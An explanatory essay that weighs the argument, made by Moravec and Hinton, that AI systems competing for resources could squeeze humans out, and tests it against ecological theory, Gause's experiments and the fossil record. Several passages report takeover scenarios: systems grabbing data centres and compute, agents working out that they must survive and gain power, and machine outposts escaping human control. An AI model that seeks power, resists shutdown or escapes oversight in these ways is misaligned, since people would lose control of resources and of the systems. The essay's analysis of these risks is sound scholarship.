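# Would competition among AI systems for resources leave room for humans?

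## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

The resource competition argument concerns the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Resource competition occurs when one party's use of something limited leaves less of it for another. People depend on limited resources, chiefly land, energy and materials, and machines need at least some of the same ones. According to the argument, people could lose these resources to AI systems even if no system wished them harm. If AI systems became better than people at winning such resources, people would lose ground to them, much as weaker species and societies have lost ground in the past. If the AI systems were also competing with one another, none could leave a share for humans without falling behind the others.

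The best-known version of the argument is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999). A year later Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted the central passage in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in founding modern AI, has made a related argument in lectures and interviews since at least February 2024.

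### Moravec's argument and his qualification

The passage that Joy reprinted opens with a generalisation about nature: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec's example is South America. Ten million years ago the sea separated it from North America, and marsupials lived there, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose. Placental mammals came in from the north, and on Moravec's telling they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. (Whether the fossils bear him out is a separate matter.)

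Ecologists would say that the two groups overlap in their niche, the set of resources and conditions a species lives on. When one competitor disappears completely from a place because another takes the resource they both depend on, ecologists call it competitive exclusion. This is a strong prediction, and it often seems to fail in nature. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes an unresolved puzzle that the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson named the paradox of the plankton. A flask of seawater holds many species living on the same few nutrients, although theory predicts that only one would survive.

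In a completely free market, Moravec writes, robotic industries would compete hard among themselves for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could no longer buy the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence". In this argument, humans are priced out first because they have the least to spend.

In Moravec's account, the marsupials lost directly to animals that were better at living the way they did, while humans would lose as bystanders to a contest between other parties. Whether the history of South America is right therefore doesn't settle whether bidding for resources would affect prices in the way he describes.

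Moravec thought governments could delay the squeeze. "There is probably some breathing room", he continues, because the marketplace is not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and by using that power judiciously they could keep human populations "in high style" on what robots produce, "perhaps for a long while". Five years earlier, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) had described in some detail how this would work. Taxes on robot companies would fund public pensions, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Each company would have a body of law built into its software, anti-trust rules would break up any company that grew too large, and the law-abiding companies would jointly suppress outlaws, by force if necessary.

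James Case's *Progress in Robotics* (2000), a review of *Robot*, reports that Moravec modelled such a society on the oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf, with robots in place of the foreign guest workers. Case thought most human workers would probably become unemployable at any wage within Moravec's forty-year horizon. Those workers could not earn money to bid for resources, so they would depend entirely on the tax.

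Moravec did not expect this arrangement to hold throughout space. In the 1994 talk, heavy taxes on large and dangerous plants push companies to move their research off Earth. Some of these outposts lose their parent firms, end up beyond the control of human voters and redesign themselves, which gradually weakens their built-in laws. An entity there that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", meaning that another takes over its space, materials and energy. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on Earth before converting themselves into machines and leaving. But he expected compromise or merger to settle most conflicts, and he expected a reputation for decency to be an advantage, because trustworthy entities would find partners more easily than cheats would.

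Joy quoted the passage, including the qualification about taxes, and called it "a textbook dystopia". He wrote that in Moravec's view humans "clearly face extinction". That is a fair summary for the long run, since Moravec had already written in *Mind Children* (1988) that human DNA would lose "the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition". But it omits that Moravec thought of intelligent machines as "children of our minds" and was content for them to take humanity's place.

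Joy also cited the passage to support an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that people would let machines make more and more of their decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide". In Kaczynski's argument, disaster comes from dependence on machines and doesn't require competition for resources.

### Hinton's version

Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024, and Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, summarised it the following week. Hinton argued that if superintelligent systems compete with each other, a survival of the fittest will set in among them: the system that grabs the most resources becomes the smartest, and competition rewards the most aggressive. The first resource that matters to such a system is computing power. Suppose that two systems are alike except that one is slightly more concerned with its own interests.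 That system acquires a few more data centres, and the extra computing power makes it more capable, which helps it to acquire the next few. After enough rounds, most of the computing in the world runs the more self-interested system, even though nobody designed that result.

Selection is the process by which variants that copy themselves or expand faster come to make up more of a population. The essay *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* breaks it into variation, selection and retention, and its examples show that it doesn't require genes. For example, when one social media platform adds infinite scroll and keeps its users longer, competing platforms have to do the same or become less competitive.

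According to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) report, Hinton also said that digital intelligence "does not evolve", which should make it less prone to religion and war than humans are. This is in some tension with his warning. The two are consistent if the remark is about where such systems come from and the warning is about what would happen once several of them were competing. On that reading, the danger depends on there being several systems that are free to compete.

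Hinton's later statements changed the emphasis of his argument. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records an interview of 9 July 2025 in which he started from a single AI agent. He said that any agent with a goal will find that more power helps, and will work out that it must survive to achieve anything. Digital systems might keep "analogue things like us" to run the power stations, and after that would not need people. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at about 20 per cent, and called such numbers "gut feelings". By late May 2026 the competitors in his argument were companies. Lichtenberg's *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (2026) reports that Hinton told a conference in New York that competition between warring bands had made human ancestors loyal to their own group and vicious to others, and that the race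 between AI companies would likewise produce beings that are not nice to people. In a June 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, he said he wanted "intelligent design of these beings" instead of design by economic competition.

The 2024 lecture and the 2026 version describe different selection processes. In the lecture, the AI systems take resources themselves, while in the 2026 version people still choose which systems to build, and choose badly because they are in a hurry. Regulators could in principle change what companies build, but they might have no control over AI systems that already acquire resources for themselves.

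Critics have challenged the argument's biology and its use of the word "beings". The essay *The selfish machine* warns that humans, themselves products of a brutal contest, are tempted to project their "own Darwinian demons" onto machines with a different origin. This is a good objection to the assumption that AI systems will be grasping because animals are. It has less force against Hinton's 2024 argument, in which competition among AI systems makes them grasping, whatever their ancestry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Lichtenberg quotes, replied to the New York talk that language models are "interactive fiction" and that nobody is creating beings. He may be right, but systems without any inner life could still compete for resources, as plants compete for light. The argument requires only that AI systems acquire resources and hold on to them.

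### What "capable" means, and what can happen to the weaker party

Hinton and Moravec both move between intelligence and success without distinguishing them. According to Gardels, Hinton said in the Romanes Lecture that history offers little evidence of less intelligent beings escaping domination by more intelligent ones. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", which *The selfish machine* cites, gives an example: gorillas are stronger than people but live at their mercy.

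For the resource argument, "capable" has to mean able to win resources, and intelligence is only one source of that ability. Moravec credits the northern mammals in his example with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and only the last of these has anything to do with thinking. A highly intelligent AI system that cannot own property, sign a contract or keep its own power supply running is a weak competitor for land, and a less intelligent company with a good lawyer may beat it.

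Losing a competition, moreover, can mean quite different things for the loser:

- Extinction, as with the marsupials in Moravec's account.
- Survival on the margins. A marginal habitat is a place where a group can live but does worse than in the places it would otherwise occupy. The group keeps itself alive there, usually because the stronger party has little use for the place.
- Dependence. A dependant is a group that survives on resources which a stronger group controls and chooses to provide or leave alone. The Futurist (1999) reports Moravec's musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. Life can be very comfortable on these terms, and it lasts as long as the choice does.
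- Secure coexistence, in which the weaker party holds what it needs and the stronger party either does not want it or cannot take it.

You can't reliably tell from a group's comfort which of these positions it is in. Moravec's pensioners live in luxury, and their position is close to secure coexistence as long as human voters really can tax the robot companies and rewrite their software. If voters lose that control but the payments continue, the pensioners become dependants, even though their daily lives may not change. Hinton now openly recommends dependence. In an interview with Hejuan Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he proposed building AI systems that care for people as a mother cares for her child, and said that "we are the babies". He says a baby controlling its mother is the only case of a less intelligent party controlling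 a more intelligent one.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The argument joins two claims that can be true or false independently. One may be called the displacement claim: when a more capable group wants the resources on which a less capable group lives, the less capable group ends up on the margins or disappears. The evidence for it comes from animals and from human history. It needs these premises:

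1. Both groups need the same resource, and there is not enough of it for both.
2. The more capable group goes on expanding until the shortage bites. Something else may stop it earlier. One proposed answer to the plankton puzzle, which Quanta Magazine describes, is that a species on its way to winning feeds a growing population of its own predators.
3. The weaker group cannot hold its ground by other means, such as being the better competitor in some places or having something to trade.
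4. Whatever decided the past cases would also be present between AI systems and humans.

Even if all four are granted, humans might live on as dependants, as many animals do. The other claim, which can be called the no-dependants claim, rules this out: AI systems competing with each other would not keep humans alive on resources the systems could use themselves.

Here it matters how many AI systems there are. A single dominant AI is one system, or one unified group of systems, that no rival can resist. It could leave humans a continent if its goals inclined it to, because nobody would be in a position to punish the waste. Rival AI systems are several systems with different goals, none of which can overpower all the others, and each has to watch what its generosity costs. The no-dependants claim therefore assumes rivals, and it needs more besides:

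1. Keeping humans alive has a real opportunity cost, meaning that the holder gives up something of value by not putting the land, energy, sunlight and materials to their best other use.
2. The cost falls unevenly, so that a system which spares humans pays and its rivals do not.
3. The competition is close enough, or lasts long enough, for that difference to decide which systems expand.
4. Sparing humans brings no advantage that makes up for the cost, such as the reputation for decency that Moravec expected to be worth having.

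Moravec's tax is meant to remove the competitive disadvantage of supporting humans. If every robot company pays for human pensions at the same rate, none falls behind another by paying, however fierce the competition. The tax stops working at his frontier in space, where companies beyond the tax collector's reach can keep the money and put it into growth. Hinton relies on AI systems to restrain each other. He told Zhao that if one AI "mother" went rogue, only other AI mothers could keep it under control. Rival systems would then protect humans by opposing any system that took what humans live on. This requires that enough of the strong systems care about humans to begin with, and that caring does not make them weaker.

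## When two species need the same resource, must the weaker one disappear?

Not always. In the standard model of competition, the weaker species survives if its needs differ enough from those of the stronger one, and the model gives an exact condition for how much is enough. Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy developed it separately in the 1920s and early 1930s. It has one equation for each species. If N₁ is the number of the stronger species and N₂ the number of the weaker, the equations are:

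Growth of species 1 = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − aN₂) / K₁

Growth of species 2 = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − bN₁) / K₂

- r is a species' growth rate per individual when it has plenty of everything.
- K is its carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can support when no competitor is present.
- The part of each equation that is divided by K gives the share of the carrying capacity that is still unused. When this share is close to 1, the population grows at nearly its full rate r. At 0 it stops growing, and below 0 it shrinks.
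- b is what one individual of the stronger species costs the weaker species. If b is 0.5, that individual uses up as much of the weaker species' capacity as half an individual of the weaker species would. The number a is the same cost in the other direction.

The weaker species can last if it can recover from near extinction when the stronger one has grown to K₁. The room left for the weaker species is then K₂ − bK₁. If that is more than zero, the few survivors multiply and the species recovers. The stronger species must also be able to recover when it is rare, so the two coexist when bK₁ is less than K₂ and aK₂ is less than K₁. This means each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's.

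Suppose that the stronger species has a carrying capacity of 100 and the weaker one 60, and that an individual of either costs the other species half as much as one of its own kind does. The stronger species at full strength takes up 50 of the weaker one's 60 places. Ten are left, so the weaker species survives, and the two settle at about 93 and 13. Small changes to these numbers can alter the outcome completely:

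| Capacity of stronger | Capacity of weaker | Cost to weaker (b) | Cost to stronger (a) | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93 and 13 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100 and 0 |
| 110 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 107 and 7 |
| 130 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 130 and 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.7 | 2 | Whichever is established first keeps the other out |

Even in the first row, where the two species coexist, the weaker one loses more than three quarters of its numbers, while the stronger one loses about 7 per cent. In the second row, each individual of the stronger species does more damage, and the weaker species disappears. The fourth row matters more for the argument about AI. There the stronger species has only found a way to support more of its own kind, while the harm each individual does and the overlap between the two species' needs stay the same.

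### Gause's test tubes

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), tested the equations on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. He put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 of the larger *Paramecium caudatum* into a tube with five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of one kind of bacterium. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the animals sank, then replaced the old liquid with a fresh dose. Every other day he also rinsed out the waste. The bacteria could not multiply in the solution, so the food supply stayed the same each day, much as sunlight keeps arriving in nature. He took out a tenth of each culture daily to count the animals, then destroyed the sample.

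*P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each grew and then levelled off when kept in separate tubes. When they shared a tube in the experiments with the least food, both grew for about five days, until together they were eating all the food Gause supplied. By volume, there were then about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, *P. aurelia* gained at the other's expense until *P. caudatum* was gone. Gause reports that competition between these two species under his conditions always ended with one completely displacing the other.

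Gause's measurements also show how narrow the winner's advantage can be. On the same food, *P. aurelia* alone built up 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone built up 64, so each unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much food as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. If we put those figures into the equations, neither species wins, and any mixture that eats all the food stays as it is. Gause thought his own daily counting gave *P. aurelia* the advantage. Each time he removed a tenth of both populations, *P. aurelia* bred faster, replaced its losses first and took some of the food that had been feeding *P. caudatum*. The growth rate r can therefore determine which species wins when something repeatedly reduces both populations, even though r does not appear in the condition for coexistence.

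*P. aurelia* was the stronger species only under some conditions. The bacterium in the tubes gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth*, found that under different conditions *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* withstood waste better. So the winner depends on whether food or waste is the main problem. Temperature can also determine which species wins. Lecture notes from Weber State University describe a pair of species in which one died out at 29.1 degrees and the other at 32.3.

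Gause also observed that *P. caudatum*, the eventual loser, grew better in the shared tube than it did alone during the first days. He thought this was probably because the food was too dense for it at first and the other species thinned the food out. A species can benefit from a competitor that later displaces it, so the benefits that people get from AI early on are weak evidence about how a later competition for resources would go.

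*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. According to Macmillan's textbook account, *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, their tubes held both bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* ate mainly bacteria, as *P. aurelia* did, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast, a division that ecologists call resource partitioning. Bacteria contaminated some of Gause's other yeast cultures, so the diets may have been less distinct than this.

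The equations still describe these experiments well. Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) used *gauseR*, a software package containing Gause's data, to fit them to the competition between *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, and got a close match. They could not get a fit for an experiment by the ecologist Carl Huffaker, in which predatory mites hunted other mites across a grid of oranges for 60 weeks. The mite populations kept rising and falling, but the size and length of the swings changed over time. Huffaker studied predation rather than competition, but his experiment suggests that equations that treat a habitat as a single well-mixed tube may do badly where animals can be in different parts of it.

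### On a single resource, the most frugal species wins

The numbers a and b measure how much competitors harm each other, but they don't show why. *Resource competition and technological diversity*, which applies the same mathematics to rival technologies, gives a version of Volterra's model that does. In this version, each species' growth falls in proportion to the total amount of food that both species eat, so each stops growing at some level of total consumption. Unless those levels are identical, one species is still growing after the other has begun to shrink, and it keeps growing until the other is gone.

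The American ecologist David Tilman turned this into a rule that biologists can check by growing each species alone. Each species has a resource level at which births just balance deaths, which Tilman called R* (pronounced "R star"). The population grows and uses up more of the resource when the resource is above that level, and declines when it is below. When several species depend on one resource, the rule predicts that the species with the lowest R* will displace all the others.

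Suppose two algae share a tank. One needs five units of phosphate per litre to maintain its population, and the other needs three. While phosphate is plentiful, both multiply. Once they have drawn it down to five units, the first stops growing, but the second continues until only three units are left, which is too little for the first to survive. This happens even if the first alga is bigger or grows faster when phosphate is plentiful.

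Under this rule, intelligence helps a species compete only to the extent that it lets the species live on less. In a market like the one Moravec described, a high price acts like a low level of phosphate, and the bidder that can pay the most for energy or land and still keep going lasts longest. An intelligent system that earns little from each unit of electricity could lose to a simple one that earns a lot.

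Laboratory experiments have mostly supported the rule. In many studies of plankton, the species with the lowest R* took over, and species persisted together when different nutrients limited them. In an experiment with bacteria, microbiologists kept two kinds on glucose in a vessel through which fresh liquid flowed, and varied how long the liquid stayed inside. One kind displaced the other at every setting. When they added a protozoon, a single-celled predator that ate both kinds, both survived. This directly supports the idea, mentioned earlier as an answer to the plankton puzzle, that predators can keep a stronger competitor from eliminating a weaker one.

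Tilman's rule applies when all competitors draw on a common pool. Algae in a tank, for example, share the phosphate in the water, and none of them can keep the others from it. Land is different, because a wasteful occupant who can keep others out may hold on to it against a frugal rival. The rule therefore fits bidding for electricity on an open market better than seizing or defending territory.

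### How different is different enough?

Under Tilman's rule, the weaker competitor for a single resource is unlikely to survive, but few species live on only one resource. Ecologists now usually approach the general case through modern coexistence theory, developed by the ecologist Peter Chesson. In this theory, the outcome depends on two things. Differences in average competitive ability, called fitness differences, push the weaker species out, while differences in what the species live on and where and when they use it, called niche differences, help it persist.

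Niche differences protect the weaker species because they help it most when it is rare. If two bird species eat mostly different seeds and one becomes scarce, more of its preferred seeds go uneaten, so the remaining birds are well fed and raise more young. Ecologists call this effect stabilising. They call an effect equalising if it only narrows the gap in ability between the species, as when hunters take more of the dominant one. Equalising effects make exclusion slower or less likely, but if two species have exactly the same niche, the one with even a tiny remaining advantage eventually excludes the other.

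Niche overlap between two species runs from 0, where they share nothing, to 1, where they share everything. In theory, they can coexist as long as the ratio of the stronger species' fitness to the weaker's is less than 1 divided by the overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, the weaker species can survive if the stronger is less than twice as fit. At 0.9, an advantage of just over 11 per cent excludes the weaker species, while at 0.1 it can survive a nearly tenfold disadvantage.

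In the example with 100 and 60, the overlap is √(ab) = 0.5 and the advantage is (K₁/K₂) × √(b/a) = 1.67. That is under the limit of 2, so both species survive. Raising b to 0.7 increases the overlap to 0.59, which lowers the limit to 1.69, and raises the advantage to 1.97. The advantage now exceeds the limit, so the weaker species dies out. In Gause's tubes with *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, the competitive effect was 1.64 in one direction and 0.61 in the other. Their product is 1, which means complete overlap, so even a slight advantage for one species was enough to eliminate the other.

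Under this limit, how much stronger one competitor is matters, not only which one is stronger. A slightly weaker species can survive if its needs differ modestly from its rival's. But if AI systems were a thousand times better than people at turning resources into growth, the limit would allow coexistence only if the overlap in needs were less than one part in a thousand. Under this theory, then, a great deal depends on the separate question of how much AI systems would need of what people need.

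The theory is better established in mathematics and laboratory cultures than in the wild. In 2010 the ecologists Adam Siepielski and Mark McPeek proposed a demanding test in which researchers remove a species, reintroduce it at very low numbers and see whether it recovers. Of the 323 papers they reviewed, all published since 1972, 7 had run such a test and 3 offered weaker evidence of the same kind. In some plant communities where researchers have measured both niche differences and fitness differences, the niche differences greatly outweighed the fitness differences. That is encouraging for weaker competitors, but researchers could only measure the plants that had survived.

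### Moving to a different niche

A species that overlaps too much with a competitor may be able to reduce the overlap. Competition favours individuals that happen to use what the competitor leaves, so over many generations the two species diverge, a process called character displacement. Macmillan describes an example from the Galápagos, where the small ground finch drinks a lot of cactus nectar on some islands but eats more seeds and insects on islands where a carpenter bee competes for the nectar. The nectar-feeding finches also have smaller wingspans, presumably because this helps them to get around the flowers.

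People can do something similar much faster than evolution does, by taking up new work or moving elsewhere. But this helps only if the competitor doesn't follow. The carpenter bee's body is suited to flowers, so it won't start cracking seeds. Such trade-offs are common in nature, because a body that suits one way of life is usually worse at another, and they are a large part of why there are so many species. A competitor that could redesign itself for each new task would be much less constrained, so people who left one niche to escape it might soon have to leave the next one too.

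### Refuges, head starts and empty ground

A weaker species may still survive in a refuge, a place where the stronger species cannot live or does worse. Gause pointed out that nature contains many niches with different conditions, so each of two competing species can win in some of them and both can persist. A refuge protects the weaker species as long as the stronger one's limits don't change. If farmland were people's refuge from machines because machines had no use for it, a new way of generating power from farmland would remove that refuge without anybody attacking it.

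The last row of the table shows another way for the weaker species to survive. There each species harms the other so much that neither can get started where the other is already established, which ecologists call a priority effect. Humans got here first and own nearly everything, but being first does not by itself protect a species. In the example, the weaker species keeps its place because each of its members harms the newcomer twice as much as one of the newcomer's own kind does. Human law might have a comparable effect if it actually stopped AI systems from holding property or buying power without permission. Without some obstacle of that sort, a head start only delays the result. *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations*, an experiment with flour beetles, varied both when species arrived and how long they then competed. As its title indicates, the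 effects of a change in timing depend on how many generations follow.

Finally, a poor competitor may survive by reaching empty ground quickly. In a landscape where storms or fires regularly clear some patches, the better competitor takes over any patch it reaches, but there are always empty patches it hasn't reached yet. A weaker species can live in these if it founds new colonies before it loses the old ones. In the simplest version of this model, the weaker species has to spread more than twice as fast as the dominant one if the dominant one occupies half of the patches, and more than ten times as fast if it occupies nine tenths. Two groups of lice on pigeons coexist in roughly this way. Body lice compete better, while wing lice are better at hitching a ride to new birds.

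This is probably the least useful of these escapes for humans. People grow up slowly and need air, water and food wherever they go, and the space outposts Moravec imagined belonged to machines. Even on Earth, a company can copy software into a new data centre much faster than people can raise a new generation.

### When the competitors can plan

Under the law Gause drew from his results, each species has a potential rate of multiplication and achieves as much of it as the unused opportunity for growth allows. *Paramecium* does not choose to leave food uneaten, but a competitor that can look ahead may stop growing well before it hits a shortage, as many human families do when they choose to have few children. It may also take more than it needs, for example by buying up land so that a rival cannot have it. The equations therefore show what happens if AI systems keep expanding until something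 runs out, but not how far they would expand.

The model also treats the traits of each species as fixed. This was only approximately true even in Gause's tubes, where the effect of *P. aurelia* on *P. caudatum* changed from helpful to harmful within days. Flour beetles breed at different rates depending on where they grew up. Competitors that plan can partly choose the effects a and b, since either side can switch to another source of energy, reduce waste, or deliberately make life harder for the other. Foresight would help people because they could act while they still controlled most of what they needed, whereas *P. caudatum* could not prepare on the fifth day for what was coming. But it would also help AI systems, which might choose to wait if they expected to be stronger later.

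The equations also leave out bargaining. The term bN₁ represents harm that the weaker species can neither refuse nor charge for. Among people, owners can sell, rent and sue, and rivals can agree on a border that leaves both better off than a fight would. Anti-trust law, such as Moravec's rule for breaking up companies that grew too large, is the human counterpart of a predator that has a stabilising effect by attacking whatever is most common. Such arrangements can keep a weaker party going even when niche overlap is high, but they need someone strong enough to enforce them, and nothing in ecology shows who that would be.

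Deliberate killing makes the theory fail in the opposite direction. In principle the coefficients can include its effect because, as Mühlbauer and colleagues explain, they aren't tied to any specific way that one species affects another. But a planner could destroy a group whose needs hardly overlap with its own because it expected trouble from that group later, and measuring the overlap would not predict this.

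Protection can save a species that competition or predation would otherwise eliminate. In another of Gause's experiments, *Paramecium* shared its tubes with *Didinium*, which eats it. Both species survived because Gause added more of each from time to time, not because they reached a balance.

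## Have stronger competitors pushed animals into marginal habitats?

Many animals live on poorer land than they once did, usually because of people. Cases in which a stronger species pushed out a weaker one by taking its food are much harder to find. For the displacement claim, the cause matters as much as the result. If hunters killed off a species, that shows how dangerous a more capable neighbour can be, but it doesn't show what happens when two parties merely want the same thing.

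### The exchange between the Americas

Moravec's example was the movement of mammals across the isthmus of Panama, which palaeontologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. He was right that the outcome was lopsided. About 45 per cent of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of those in North America, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones. But South America's native hoofed mammals were placentals, not marsupials as he said, and the process took millions of years, not a few thousand. The first northern carnivores arrived about seven million years ago, and the last of the native mammal predators they supposedly displaced died out about three million years ago.

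*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) tested four explanations for the imbalance. Northern mammals might have crossed more often or split into more new genera after arriving, more of the southern natives might have died out, or the north might have had more kinds of mammal that could cross. The team used 19,878 fossils to estimate how often genera crossed, arose and died out in each period. Only 3,019 of the fossils came from South America, so they corrected for its thinner record.

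Mammals crossed between North and South America at almost the same rate in both directions, and immigrants produced new genera no faster in the south than in the north. But between the late Miocene, which ended 5.3 million years ago, and the Pliocene that followed, the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in South America and by 25 per cent in North America. South America therefore had fewer mammals left to migrate north during the Pleistocene, when migration was heaviest.

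This timing counts against Moravec's argument. During the Pliocene, South America had no more immigrant genera than North America, and the number in South America quadrupled only afterwards. The natives therefore suffered their worst losses before most of their supposed competitors had arrived. A few early arrivals could still have caused heavy losses, since each period in the analysis lasts millions of years.

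Carrillo's team did not establish what killed the natives. Most of the southern fossils from this time come from the Pampas of Argentina, where 37 per cent of genera and 53 per cent of species disappeared about 3.3 million years ago. The losses occur just above a layer of rock with evidence of a meteorite impact, and the climate was also turning cooler and drier. Predation is another possible cause, because the hoofed mammals arriving from the north had evolved alongside placental carnivores and the native grazers had not. This would explain why so many of the successful immigrants were even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and camels. Twenty-one of their genera reached South America, about 10 more than chance would predict. If so, the northern grazers moved into land that northern predators had partly emptied, and didn't need to be better at grazing.

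In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar 2020), Carrillo added parasites and disease to the list of possible causes and thought a combination was likely. He called the story that southern mammals were less competitive "oversimplified". Evidence from Panama supports him, since many southern groups did well in the tropics. Mammals of southern origin made up 5 per cent of Panama's fauna in the early Miocene and make up 57 per cent today. Similarly, in Gause's experiments with *Paramecium*, which species was stronger depended on the conditions in the tube.

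### Did the northern predators displace the southern ones?

In the best-known version of the competition story, northern carnivores pushed out the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials. The idea was natural because northern carnivores eventually filled the same roles. One sparassodont, *Thylacosmilus*, had sabre teeth like those of the northern cat *Smilodon*.

Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, checked whether sparassodonts and northern carnivores had ever been in a position to compete. They compiled the known species of each group, estimated body weights, and inferred diets from how much of a key tooth was suited to grinding. At first glance, their species counts support competition as the explanation. Sparassodonts began to decline when the first northern carnivores appeared,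 falling from seven known species to two before going extinct.

But those first carnivores were small omnivores of the raccoon family, while about nine in ten sparassodont species lived almost entirely on meat, so the two groups probably competed little for food. Northern carnivores with a diet like the sparassodonts' came too late to compete with them. The first small one appears in the fossil record about 0.8 million years after the last small sparassodont, and *Smilodon* appears 1.2 to 2 million years after *Thylacosmilus*.

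Known fossils can easily give the wrong dates for when animals first appeared and when they disappeared, and Prevosti and his co-authors found that periods with more fossil sites also yield more species. An early *Smilodon* could have lived in South America without anyone having found its fossils. Prevosti and his co-authors thought this unlikely, because collectors have spent more than a century searching the rocks that hold the last sparassodonts.

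Later studies agree. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, found that the number of northern carnivore species had no effect on the sparassodont extinction rate. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which the sabre-tooths *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon* lived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between *Thylacosmilus* and the main South American *Smilodon* was only 0.1. The overlap with a second *Smilodon* species was 0.34, but nobody has found that species in Argentina, where all the *Thylacosmilus* fossils come from. The comparison is weak evidence by itself because it rests on 28 fossils from the two million years that matter most. They also cite work that dates the start of high sparassodont extinction rates to 16 or 17 million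 years ago, long before any northern carnivore arrived.

A better case for displacement comes from modern Australia, where Europeans introduced foxes and cats. Native marsupial predators have declined where these introduced predators live and increased again where people removed the foxes and cats, a test that fossils can't provide. But foxes also kill small marsupials, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the harm came from lost food. Killing and competition for food are often hard to separate among carnivores, because a predator that kills a rival also gets the rival's prey. *Macroecological Evidence for Competitive Regional-Scale Interactions* cites research in which killings by other carnivore species account for up to 68 per cent of deaths in some species.

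### Where shrinking species survive

If stronger competitors push weaker ones to the margins, declining species should end up in the worst parts of their old range. Ecologists long expected the last survivors to be near the middle of the range instead, because populations are supposed to be densest there, where conditions suit the species best.

Robert Channell tested this for his doctoral thesis, *A geography of extinction*, by comparing the historical and remaining ranges of 245 species. On every continent except Africa, the remaining populations tended to be near the edge of the species' historical range. Species that lived on both islands and a mainland survived better on the islands, and larger patches lasted longer than smaller ones. *Dynamic biogeography and conservation of endangered species* (Channell and Lomolino, 2000) brought the finding to a wide audience in *Nature*.

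Declining species may survive at the edges of their ranges because threats reach those places last, rather than because stronger competitors pushed them there. Threats such as hunters, ploughs, rats or disease usually arrive from one direction and spread, and they may never reach an island. If destruction spreads like this, animals at the far edge survive because of distance, whether their land is good or bad. Channell and Lomolino's *Trajectories to extinction* (2000) compared this contagion-like pattern with the older prediction, that species last longest in the middle of their range, in 309 declining species. The older prediction also had a weak foundation. *Genetic and demographic consequences of range contraction patterns during biological annihilation* notes that the evidence that populations are densest in the middle is mixed.

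Britnell, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological marginalization is widespread and increases extinction risk in mammals*, distinguished living at the geographic edge of a range from living in poor conditions. They compared where 4,785 land mammal species live now with estimates of where they would live without human pressure, and found that 627 of them, or 13 per cent, had lost range. For these species, they combined temperature, rainfall, altitude and slope into three scales and measured how far each species' present conditions were from the centre of its former conditions.

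Most of the species with shrunken ranges had moved towards extremes of climate or terrain, and those that had lost more range tended to be further from the centre of their old conditions. They were not consistently nearer the geographical edge of their old range. Species in extreme conditions also faced a higher risk of extinction, even after accounting for how much range they had lost, but living near the geographical edge made no difference to that risk.

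Animals ended up in marginal habitats mainly because of human land use. People farm and settle flat, fertile land near water, which leaves the steep, dry and cold places for wildlife. Parks follow the same pattern because governments usually created them after the farms, on land few people wanted to farm. A species confined to a park can therefore be living in conditions that suit it poorly.

This study is the strongest evidence that a more capable party drives others into marginal habitats. But body size, range size and the share of former range under human use together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in range loss among species. The study also inferred poor habitat from unusual conditions, without measuring how well each population did there. Some species were not pushed into unusual conditions at all. Grevy's zebra has lost about 90 per cent of its range, but conditions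 in what remains are close to the centre of those it used to live in.

### The bison in the forest

Some animals have lived in marginal habitat for so long that people mistake it for their natural home. Kerley, Kowalczyk and Cromsigt (2012) called these animals refugee species in *Conservation implications of the refugee species concept and the European bison*. A refugee species can no longer reach its best habitat and is confined to worse places, where it lives at lower density and survives and breeds less successfully.

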